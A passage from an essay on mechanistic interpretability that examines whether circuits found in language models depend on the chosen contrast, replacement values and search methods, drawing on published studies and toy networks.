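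The researchers used two scores, each with a maximum of 1. The *removal score* measures how much of the change disappears when they set the heads' outputs to zero. The *recovery score* measures how closely they can reproduce the change by giving the heads their average outputs from prompts with the other number of Bs.

They then kept the selected heads fixed and tried eight combinations of replacement methods, including zeros, averages, values copied from other prompts, and random values with the same statistics as real ones. The table gives the lowest scores for each order of the letters.

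| Order of the letters | Lowest removal score | Lowest recovery score |
|---|---|---|
| all Bs first | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| all Cs first | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| alternating | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| random | 0.71 | 0.68 |

The heads had an effect under every method, but Li and colleagues required a removal score of at least 0.85 and a recovery score of at least 0.70 for a set to pass. In all four orders, at least one method gave a removal score below 0.85. Someone using only that method would have judged the same set of heads inadequate.

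Another of their experiments changed the list of heads while keeping the prompts and the two answers the same, by selecting heads with only one of the two scores. Selecting by removal gave an average of 5 heads, with an overlap of 0.58 with the sets selected by both scores equally. Selecting by recovery gave an average of 6.25 heads, with an overlap of 0.65. Each list also did better on the test used to select it. The heads selected by removal scored 0.89 on removal and 0.65 on recovery, while those selected by recovery scored 0.73 on removal and 0.90 on recovery.

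Here the list of components changed although the question about "various" and "successful" did not. This somewhat supports van Fraassen's view, because a good part of each list depended on a choice that nothing in the network seems to settle. But the support is limited, because the two scores differ much as noising and denoising do, and they can disagree in any network with backup components. The replacement value and the purpose of the test changed together, so the experiment doesn't show which of them altered the list.

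Li and Janson's objection that a replacement value can give later components misleading information applies to averages as well as zeros. Someone could still defend the view that the network supplies the contrast by taking only one of these lists seriously, but the defense wouldn't show which list to keep.

OpenAI reported a related difficulty in November 2025 in its work on transformers in which most of the weights are zero. Good scores were easier to get with patching than with mean replacement, but the circuits found with patching were less satisfying. This may be because components outside the circuit can still supply whatever the two prompts have in common, as in the Colosseum example.

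### Four ways to hide a repeat

*Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of different counterfactuals for one question. It studies ESM-3, a protein language model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model takes a protein as a sequence of amino acids, each written as a letter, and predicts any that the researchers have hidden. Many proteins contain the same segment twice, sometimes with mutations, so the model can fill a gap in one copy by using the other.

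The researchers altered only the copy without the gap. They searched for circuits using four kinds of alteration, shown here for the segment KLRHQLSFYGVAFALG.

| Alteration | Altered segment | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| replace every amino acid with its likeliest evolutionary substitute | RIKYEIAYFAISYSIA | keeps the chemistry similar |
| replace half of them with very unlikely substitutes | KLRHQDWPDGRWPALI | makes the chemistry of that half very different |
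| shuffle the segment | QLFHYGARFLKLSAVG | keeps the same amino acids in a different order |
| mask the whole segment | (all hidden) | removes the amino acids' identity |

All four alterations were meant to approximate what the model would do if the protein had no repeat. Pomerants and colleagues first checked that each alteration reduced the model's accuracy much more than the same alteration to a control segment elsewhere in the protein did. They then looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 85%, measured by the log-probability of the correct amino acid.

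The most likely substitutes gave the smallest circuits, though for exact repeats the unlikely substitutes gave circuits about as small. Most components of these small circuits also appeared in the circuits found with the other alterations. A circuit found with one alteration was about as faithful when the researchers scored it with another. They concluded that the choice of counterfactual affects the circuit's size more than its mechanism.

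The difference in size is expected, because patching misses whatever two closely matched runs have in common. When a mask replaces an amino acid, even a component that only detects whether an amino acid is present may behave differently. The larger circuits may therefore explain slightly broader behavior. Some of the overlap is also weaker evidence of similarity than it seems, because a large circuit will contain more of a small one even by chance.

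Pomerants and colleagues also repeated their search for individual neurons. When they shuffled the segment, they again found 83% of the neurons they had identified using the most likely substitutes, and 73.5% of those they had matched to a biological concept, such as a group of chemically similar amino acids. Some neurons may be missing because of ordinary variation between searches, but the details of the account still depend more on the counterfactual than its outline does.

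The agreement on the outline supports the idea that a single causal model underlies the different results. It counts against the claim that circuits vary freely with the researcher's choices, but van Fraassen's view doesn't depend on a claim that strong. His defenders can say that the researchers got much the same answer each time because they were comparing "repeat" with "no repeat" in all four cases.

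ESM-3's responses to the different counterfactuals also give a little support to the view that the network supplies the contrast. The likeliest substitutes picked out the relevant components along with fewer irrelevant ones than the other counterfactuals did. The researchers chose them as their main counterfactual for that reason, but a smaller circuit is better only for someone who wants a short list of components.

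### A different pair of answers

Li and colleagues also replaced "various" and "successful" with other pairs of answers, repeated their search for heads, and compared the new heads with the original ones.

| Answers | Overlap with the original heads | Scores of the new heads (removal, recovery) | Scores of the original heads (removal, recovery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" and "no" | 0.61 | 0.81, 0.85 | 0.77, 0.81 |
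| "A" and "B" | 0.39 | 0.86, 0.88 | 0.70, 0.74 |
| "cat" and "dog" | 0.24 | 0.64, 0.70 | 0.38, 0.43 |

For "cat" and "dog", most of the heads were new. The original heads still had a removal score of 0.38, while random heads from the same layers averaged less than 0.08. So some heads affected the model's preference between answers for several pairs, and others did so only for particular pairs.

Some of the difference for "yes" and "no" may not come from the new answers. When Li and colleagues kept the original answers but drew new random orders of the letters, three searches gave overlaps between 0.56 and 0.86. But with the three fixed orders, repeated searches always found the same heads.

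In a further experiment, the researchers kept the prompts and the selected heads and changed only the answers, the two tokens whose logits they compared. They tried 256 pairs of tokens with each of the four orders, and the heads passed on both scores in only 6% of the 1,024 combinations. This standard is demanding, and in the main experiment the heads for "all Cs first" failed it even with the answers used to select them. So a failure doesn't mean that the heads had no effect, but strong effects on an arbitrary pair of tokens were clearly uncommon.

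Van Fraassen's theory predicts this dependence on the foil, but so does the idea of a single causal model. As in the table for Paris and Rome, one record of what the heads add is enough to calculate their direct contributions for every pair of tokens. A head that separates "yes" from "no" may hardly matter for "cat" and "dog", so the list of important heads changes when researchers compare different tokens, even if the account of the network stays the same.

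A study of false arithmetic gives a clearer example of a foil that hides a component. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave language models prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5, 3+3=", which suggest the answer 7. They compared these with ordinary prompts such as "1+1=2, 2+2=4, 3+3=" and used path patching to look for the heads responsible for Gemma-2 (9B) answering 7 rather than 6.

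They found three groups of heads. The first seems to detect that the answers in the examples are one too high. The second, the *function induction heads*, carries this information to the final sum and adds 1. The third, in the last two layers, probably combines the results. With 16 examples in the prompt, the model gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. When the researchers replaced the outputs of the six main function induction heads with their outputs from the ordinary prompts, the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

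This contrast leaves out the components that calculate 3+3, because both prompts contain that sum. If the counterfactual prompt kept the false examples but ended with "2+3=", both runs would require adding 1, and patching would presumably find the components that do the ordinary addition. Each experiment would explain a different part of why the model answers 7.

Ye and colleagues then examined how the function induction heads affect all ten digits. They used simple prompts such as "2=2, 3=", to which the model should answer 3, and added each head's output to the running sum. One head raised the logit of the digit one greater than the expected answer, another raised the logits of all larger digits, and a third lowered the logit of the digit one less than the expected answer.

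In the sum 3+3, the third of these heads would lower the logit of 5. Comparing 7 with 6 can't measure this effect, and the head had only a small influence in the original patching experiment. With 5 as the foil, it would presumably have ranked higher. That would have changed the list of components but not the algorithm, which would still be to notice the pattern in the examples and add 1. The researchers measured the effect on every digit, so they could see what each head contributed to many contrasts at once. On the causal-model view, this is the kind of account to give, though they had found most of the heads by comparing 7 with 6.

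### The same task with different inputs

Researchers can also keep the general form of the question and change the prompts they ask it about. In the letter experiment, for example, Li and colleagues put the Bs first, put the Cs first, or mixed them.

With the Bs first, a single head in layer 10 was enough. With the Cs first, the search selected 12 other heads. Those 12 heads also accounted for nearly all of the change in the model's preference on the prompts with the Bs first, with a recovery score of 0.96, compared with 0.97 for the single head. The single head recovered little on the prompts with the Cs first, scoring 0.13.

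The three heads selected for alternating letters did much worse on the prompts with the Bs first, with a recovery score of −0.47, although they included the head from layer 10. This is partly because the score measures the patch's error relative to the normal change in the logit difference. With the Bs first, increasing their number changed the logit difference by only 0.24, and the patch missed this target by 0.35. With alternating letters, the normal change was 1.66, so the same error would have given a score of about 0.79. A poor score can therefore reflect a small difference between the two runs as well as a poor choice of heads.

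Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits also compute different things. Their main task was copying, in which the model should continue a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" with "D". They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a control group that matched the usual distribution. For each of these five groups, they searched for a circuit three times in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits. The search removes connections one at a time if patching them has little effect.

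The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. These differences do not by themselves show that the model copies rare tokens by a special mechanism, because connections found only with rare tokens also improved performance on common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also worked across frequency bands, so later parts of the network could use activations from rare tokens in place of those from common tokens.

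Bayat Makou and colleagues call this *phantom specialization*. They found the same pattern in a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, as in "The key to the cabinets is".

To check that their methods could detect a difference where one existed, the researchers also trained small transformers on a task that required two different rules. With one cue, the model had to copy a token from the prompt, and with another it had to ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer. In six of the trained models, direct experiments confirmed that different groups of components carried out the two rules. In these models, the researchers' methods detected differences in both the connections and their function.

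This makes the negative result for rare and common tokens more convincing, but not conclusive. The test could miss an advantage smaller than roughly one to three percentage points, and it did not cover specialisation within a component or at particular positions in the text.

The study supports the idea that different circuits can implement the same algorithm. This weakens a possible argument for van Fraassen's view, that different lists of components show that researchers have found different explanations. However, the researchers always asked about the same kind of copying, so the study doesn't show what they would have found if they had asked a different question about the same prompts.

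Their scores also changed with the strictness of the test, which is unrelated to the contrast. A strict test keeps only the connections that the search selected, while a more lenient one keeps every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected outgoing connection. The lenient test gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher for the same circuits and concealed that circuits from different frequency bands were interchangeable.

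### Circuits for unrelated tasks

Addition and completing the sentence about Mary and John have little in common, so their circuits should differ on any of the three views. If they don't, the method for describing circuits may be too coarse to detect a change of question. Li and Subramani tested this by removing the circuit for one task and measuring the effect on the others.

At the level of attention heads and whole MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task only slightly more than removing another task's circuit did. The difference was 0.7 percentage points with EAP-IG and 5.4 points with relevance patching. The EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. If each circuit were a random tenth of the model, the overlap would be about 0.05.

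Much of this agreement came from MLP layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, they made up 14 of the 17 components shared by the circuits for all six tasks. Nearly every computation in the model may need these layers, just as the smoking car needs its fuel supply whether or not it smokes. Addition was a partial exception. When only the components that its circuit did not share with another task's circuit were removed, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks.

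A stable list of components is therefore poor evidence for a single correct explanation. If the list stays largely the same when the task changes from addition to indirect objects, it will probably also stay the same when researchers change the foil or the replacement value. A changed list doesn't prove that the contrast was responsible, either. For the same task, the circuits found by EAP-IG and relevance patching had an overlap of only 0.23, so changing the search method altered the list more than changing the task did.

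Neurons gave the opposite result. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own neuron circuit lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. The neuron circuits for different tasks also barely overlapped, except for two tasks that came from the same set of science questions. So the neurons in the circuit do change with the question. The findings for larger components and for neurons both held when activations were replaced with averages instead of zeros, with differences of 1.6 and 36.1 points respectively.

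But the neurons also changed from prompt to prompt within a task. For a typical combination of model and task, the neurons in the common circuit made up only 3.9% of the top neurons for an individual prompt. For attention heads and MLP layers, the figure was 88.6%. Each addition problem had its own counterfactual problem, so the question might be why the model gives 110 rather than 75 for one prompt, and why it gives 62 rather than 98 for another. Because the sum and the foil changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the variation came from each.

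Exact agreement may also be unlikely because these models have about 230,000 to 350,000 neurons, and different neurons may have similar functions. A low overlap between neuron circuits then wouldn't show that the algorithm had changed, just as the low overlap between the frequency bands doesn't.

Comparing individual attention heads sometimes shows more clearly what two tasks have in common. Ye and colleagues tested their six function induction heads on off-by-two addition, on multiple-choice questions with every answer shifted by one letter, on a cipher that shifts letters through the alphabet, and on addition in base 8. In each case, they replaced the heads' outputs with those from an ordinary version of the prompt, and the model then gave fewer shifted answers and more ordinary ones. It still gave some correct shifted answers in the multiple-choice and cipher tasks, so other components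 must have contributed.

Li and colleagues found a similar partial overlap between their letter task and ordinary language. They selected eight heads using letter prompts with "yes" and "no" as the answers, then removed them while the model judged which of two statements had more reports in its favour. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they removed random heads from the same layers and 15.2 when they removed heads selected using the reports. Since both tasks used the same two answers, the heads might help weigh evidence, or they might only help produce "yes" or "no".

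The arithmetic study gives better evidence that an algorithm can stay the same when the question changes, because sums, letters and multiple-choice answers differ so much. A single causal model explains this well if the network has a reusable part that shifts an answer it has already worked out. But Ye and colleagues always compared a shifted task with an unshifted one. They changed the fact and the foil but kept the same kind of difference between the two runs, and that difference makes these six heads stand out.

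## Whether one fixed contrast yields one explanation

Once researchers have fixed the fact, the foil, both prompts and the metric, patching measures a definite effect for each component. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) that this effect depends on the particular pair of prompts, so researchers need a contrast. But the measurements may not settle which components belong to the circuit and what those components compute.

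### Two circuits in one small network

Consider an invented network small enough to check by hand. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. It has four neurons. *Any* is active if at least one input is 1, *pair* if both are, *first only* if only the first is, and *second only* if only the second is. The network computes

total = any − pair + first only + second only

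and outputs 1 if the total is above 0.5.

| Input | *Any* | *Pair* | *First only* | *Second only* | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we keep only *any* and *pair* and set the other two neurons to zero, the totals are 0, 1, 1 and 0, so every output is right. We get the same totals if we set *any* and *pair* to zero instead. So the network contains two perfectly faithful circuits that share no neurons and use different algorithms. The first checks for at least one 1 and then rules out two 1s, while the second looks separately for each of the two acceptable inputs.

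Even with the contrast fixed, two circuits can explain the output equally well. Let the clean input be (1, 0), with output 1 as the fact, and the counterfactual input be (1, 1), with output 0 as the foil. If everything outside a circuit takes its value from the (1, 1) run, either circuit still gives a total of 1 and an output of 1. One researcher can attribute the output to *pair* being inactive, and another to *first only* being active. Both answers satisfy Lipton's difference condition, since *pair* is active on (1, 1) and *first only* is not.

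This contrast also does not determine what a neuron computes. The first input is 1 in both runs, so *pair* behaves like a neuron that copies the second input. A researcher needs another input, such as (0, 1), to tell the two apart.

An earlier study by Méloux and other researchers found such ambiguities in trained networks. They trained very small MLPs on Boolean functions (functions of true-or-false inputs) and searched exhaustively for explanations made of logic gates. They first looked for circuits and then worked out what each one computes. Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. They also tried starting from an algorithm and looking for a part of the network that matches it. Several algorithms passed the tests of causal abstraction perfectly, and an algorithm could match more than one part of the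 network.

The exhaustive search was possible only because the networks were tiny, so its results don't show how many explanations a language model's behaviour would have. A language model has far more behaviour that researchers can use to rule out hypotheses, but also far more combinations of components to consider.

### When either of two causes is enough

Experiments that change one component at a time can miss causes, as Mueller argued in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024). He uses a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, neither throw was a cause, because the other would have broken the bottle anyway.

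*Pair* and *first only* are in the same position when the four-neuron network receives (1, 0).

| Neurons given their values from (1, 1) | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 |
| *pair* | 1 | 1 |
| *first only* | 1 | 1 |
| *pair* and *first only* | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who replaces one neuron at a time and looks only at the output will find no effect. But the total falls from 2 to 1 each time, so a metric that measures the total would show an effect for both neurons. Mueller acknowledges that causes in neural networks usually add up in this way, which makes each one detectable, and notes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model. The risk of missing a cause is greater when a later component saturates. If a later neuron passed on the total but never more than 1, replacing either neuron alone would not change its output. Circuit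 searches also usually discard effects below some threshold, so they can miss a cause even when its effect is measurable.

As with any OR-like arrangement, denoising finds causes that noising misses. Putting the (1, 0) value of either *pair* or *first only* alone into the (1, 1) run changes the output from 0 to 1. Mueller therefore recommends both removing components where they are active and activating them where they are not. But to be sure of finding every cause, a researcher would have to test all combinations of components. The 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small alone form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. As a compromise, Mueller suggests greedy search, which builds up a set of components step by step.

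The backup heads that can take over from GPT-2 small's name movers are redundant in a different way, which Mueller calls *preemption*. In this version of the story, Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, and Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Mueller writes that simple ablation finds the component that acts first and misses the backup. But if the backup compensates fully, ablating the first component will show no effect either. Path patching avoids this problem because a head's direct effect on the logits doesn't include the compensation.

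Preemption is less of a problem for a contrastive explanation than simultaneous causes are. On a normal run, the name movers produce most of the model's preference for "Mary" over "John", so they help explain why it gave "Mary", much as Suzy's rock explains the broken bottle. An engineer who wants to stop the model from copying names also needs to know about the backup heads, because deleting the name movers alone would barely change the output.

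### Effects along a chain

Another difficulty is that an output may not depend on the causes of its causes. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder and would not have survived without ducking. But the hiker would have survived without the boulder, so the hiker's survival did not depend on it.

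A contrastive explanation of each step in a causal chain doesn't necessarily give one for the whole chain. Suppose a hiker sees a boulder coming, ducks and survives. The boulder's presence rather than its absence made the hiker duck rather than walk on, and ducking rather than walking on made the hiker live rather than die. Both steps contrast ducking with walking on, but ducking affects survival only if the boulder is already on its way. The boulder's presence rather than its absence therefore doesn't explain why the hiker lived rather than died.

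A similar failure occurs when a component has effects that cancel. Suppose attention head A raises the activations of neurons B and C by 3 each, and the logit difference includes B minus C. Removing A does not change the output, but removing only its effect on B lowers the logit difference by 3. A helps explain B, which helps explain the output, so whether A belongs in the circuit depends on whether every component in the circuit must affect the output or may affect only another component.

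Mueller shows that the stricter requirement can leave out how a model computes a feature. Earlier researchers had looked for the features that Pythia-70M, a very small language model, uses to continue a numbered list with "4". Their circuit included a later-layer feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing that explained how the model computes it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the metric instead of the logit difference. He found a chain from features for particular numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

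He also found features that detect numbers inside citations. These may reflect the texts in the dataset more than how the model continues lists, so he recommends testing on more varied data. Including every indirect cause would make the circuit too large to understand, so he recommends keeping only some of them. The question "why '4' rather than another token?" doesn't determine which ones to keep.

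### How much circuits vary between searches

Méloux and colleagues studied what happens when researchers repeat a circuit search under slightly different conditions. They used the sentences about Mary and John, subject–verb agreement, and *Greater-Than*, in which the model has to continue with a later year than the one in the prompt. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. When they used edge attribution patching, a fast gradient estimate of the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

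Any circuit found by averaging over prompts can therefore depend on which prompts are in the dataset. To measure this, the researchers drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats, and ran the whole search on each. They also tried paraphrases and new prompts of the same kind. The table gives averages over GPT-2 small and two Llama models with about a billion parameters each. The error is the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

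| What changed | Overlap between two circuits | Error |
|---|---|---|
| which original prompts were in the dataset | 0.56 | 44% |
| fresh prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the paraphrases did not cover subject–verb agreement. But an overlap of 0.56 is low for searches on the same model about the same general question. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the overlap is at least 0.8 over at least 100 such resampled datasets.

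Changing the search settings could make an even larger difference. For Greater-Than in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 10 connections and another gave one with 28. The reported overlap of 0.086 means they shared only three connections, yet their errors were almost the same, at 20% and 19%. The two circuits look like rival explanations of the same behaviour, although the contrast was not quite fixed because the settings included the replacement value.

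The sentences with two names allow a cleaner comparison because the contrast was the same. Two searches both took replacement values from counterfactual prompts but estimated and combined the effects differently. They gave circuits of six and nine connections, with only one in common. However, each circuit did not match the full model on 69% of the prompts, so both are poor explanations, and the result does not show that one contrast can yield two good ones.

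Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability from *non-identifiability*, which means that even unlimited data would not single out one circuit. Some of the variation they measured could disappear with larger datasets or better estimates. They suggest reporting a distribution over possible circuits instead of a single one. This would show how uncertain the search is, but not whether more data or better estimates could remove that uncertainty.

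### Fitting an algorithm to an untrained network

Testing algorithms by causal abstraction may not avoid these problems, even though different circuits can carry out the same algorithm. The test requires an alignment between the algorithm's variables and the network's activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under fairly mild assumptions that if this alignment is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs the task.

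The most important assumptions are that each layer preserves all the information about the input, and that for any required output, each layer has some activation that produces it. The other assumptions are that the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, and that the network performs the task correctly.

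The adding network from earlier shows how a false hypothesis can pass. Suppose the network starts by adding the first two of its three numbers, but a researcher claims that it starts with the last two and stores their sum, T. The base input (1, 2, 3) gives T = 5, and the source input (4, 6, 1) gives T = 7. If the network did store T, moving it from the source run to the base run should give 1 + 7 = 8.

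To make the swap, the researcher translates the network's activations into new variables, changes the one labelled T, and translates the result back. If the translation can be any reversible function, it can turn "first number 1, T = 7" into whatever activation makes the network output 8. The network then gives the predicted output even though it never adds the last two numbers first.

Sutter and colleagues showed that researchers can find such translations in practice. They used language models from the Pythia series and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Their algorithm's one internal variable recorded whether the giver was named first or second. They used a flexible neural network as the translation and reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy in untrained models with random weights. They also found alignments in trained models too small to learn the task.

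In a smaller experiment with two pairs of objects, the flexible translation failed for one algorithm, which first copies one of the four objects. Accuracy stayed near 50%, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the translation's limited capacity. Under the theorem, a perfect alignment exists, but a given training method may not find it.

Linear translations, which can rotate the space of activations but not bend it, followed the model's real abilities more closely. In Pythia-410M, they came close to perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained. This seems a good reason to prefer them, but Sutter and colleagues could not justify the preference formally. Evidence also suggests that some networks represent some concepts non-linearly, which a linear translation could miss.

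Testing on new cases is another safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. A correct account of how a model chooses between two people should also work for unfamiliar names, so this failure is a reason to reject the alignment. But the translations did generalise to new sentences when the names overlapped, so the result depends on which new cases the researcher tests.

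### Can further tests choose between circuits?

One could accept several explanations as long as each predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent move in this direction called pragmatic interpretability, which aims for success on measurable goals rather than an understanding of the model's internals. Control requires more than prediction, however. In the four-neuron network, either circuit predicts every output, but disabling only one would not stop the network from outputting 1 on (1, 0), so an engineer needs an account that includes both circuits.

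Other researchers look for tests that can distinguish between explanations that fit equally well. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* (2026), a LessWrong post by the user unruly abstractions, tests several rival subcircuits in a toy network. An earlier post in the same series, *how far can observation take us*, found that comparing inputs and outputs was not enough to choose between them. The later post treats each subcircuit as a single component and the rest of the network as its environment, and patches both between a clean run and a counterfactual run.

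| Score | What the researcher patches | Result that favours the subcircuit |
|---|---|---|
| sufficiency | the clean subcircuit into the counterfactual run | the clean output returns |
| necessity | the counterfactual subcircuit into the clean run | the clean output disappears |
| completeness | the clean environment into the counterfactual run | the clean output does not return |
| independence | the counterfactual environment into the clean run | the clean output remains |

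Several subcircuits scored perfectly on sufficiency, and several on necessity. Only one, number 34, had the highest score for both completeness and independence. But that result identified only the nodes. Those nodes could be connected in different ways, and all the leading variants scored the same.

The four scores overlap. Patching a clean subcircuit into a counterfactual environment gives the same combination as patching a counterfactual environment around a clean subcircuit. If all activations stayed fixed, sufficiency would always agree with independence, and necessity with completeness. The scores presumably differed because the unpatched part of the network recomputed its activations in response to the patch. If so, the choice of subcircuit depended partly on which part the researcher held fixed.

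These tests would not favour either of the original circuits in the four-neuron network. With (1, 0) and (1, 1) as the inputs, each circuit is sufficient and neither is necessary. The smallest set of neurons that passes all four tests is *pair* and *first only*, which come from different circuits and are the only two neurons whose activations differ between the runs. So a fixed contrast and a strict enough criterion give a definite list of components here, but the list doesn't correspond to either algorithm. It also changes with the contrast. If the counterfactual input is (0, 0) instead of (1, 1), the neurons that differ are *any* and *first only*.

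### Stating the claim in advance

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers state exactly what a claim is about and how much the evidence can establish. They want researchers to specify three things in each study. The *estimand* is the quantity that would answer the question, such as the average change in a logit difference. The *intervention class* is the set of changes the researcher may make to the network. The *equivalence class* is the set of all hypotheses that fit the available evidence equally well. They also ask researchers to state the conditions under which the conclusion should hold for new cases.

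One of their examples is a model that refuses harmful requests. If a researcher can predict refusals from the activations in one layer, that layer contains information about refusal, but the model may not use it. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested. This doesn't show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. Similarly, they write that ablating a circuit shows the effect of that ablation on the chosen prompts, "not yet a unique localisation".

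The equivalence class depends on what the researcher can do. Joshi and colleagues compare two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them and picking them up won't reveal the difference, but a magnet will. In a language model, if the sentiment and the topic of the text always change together in the data, no analysis of those data can separate sentiment features from topic features. The researcher needs cases in which only one of the two changes.

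For the four-neuron network, a researcher should report that the circuit made of *any* and *pair* and the circuit made of *first only* and *second only* are in the same equivalence class, judging by inputs and outputs alone. If the intervention class includes replacing neurons in combination, the researcher can also report that each circuit acts as a backup for the other. Reporting this keeps the researcher from claiming that either circuit is the unique explanation.

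*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) turns part of this proposal into a statistical procedure. The researcher states which inputs and interventions the result should cover and how likely each is. The procedure then estimates an average score with a margin of error that remains valid even if the researcher checks the results repeatedly and decides when to stop. In tests on GPT-2 small circuits for the sentences with two names, the procedure confirmed some claims of high faithfulness but found too little evidence for some apparent differences between methods. It can certify that a circuit scores well on the stated cases, but it could certify two different circuits for the same cases.

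### Ties and the three views

Van Fraassen's theory allows a why-question to have several true and relevant answers, so "*pair* was inactive" and "*first only* was active" can both explain why the network output 1. A researcher who has fixed the contrast may therefore still have to decide what kind of answer to give. For example, the researcher could ask for the smallest set of neurons whose replacement changes the output from 1 to 0. With (1, 1) as the counterfactual input, this criterion gives one answer, the set containing both *pair* and *first only*.

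Ties are a bigger problem for the view that the network supplies the contrast. Even if the network's training made (1, 1) the right alternative to (1, 0), the two circuits would still be equally faithful, so the right contrast would not determine which circuit is right. Defenders of this view would have to show that the network also determines which variables and which criterion to use. They might argue that linear alignments are natural for a transformer, since each layer begins by applying a linear transformation to its rescaled input. That reason would come from the network itself, but it wouldn't decide between the two circuits.

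A full causal account handles redundancy better than either circuit because it can include all four neurons and predict the result of replacing any combination of them. Rival algorithms are a greater problem for Ayonrinde and Jaburi's claim that a network contains one ideal explanation. Several algorithms can pass the same intervention tests, and with unrestricted alignments almost any algorithm can. The claim therefore needs a limit on alignments that researchers can defend independently of the explanation they prefer. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to set that limit and recommend deciding case by case.
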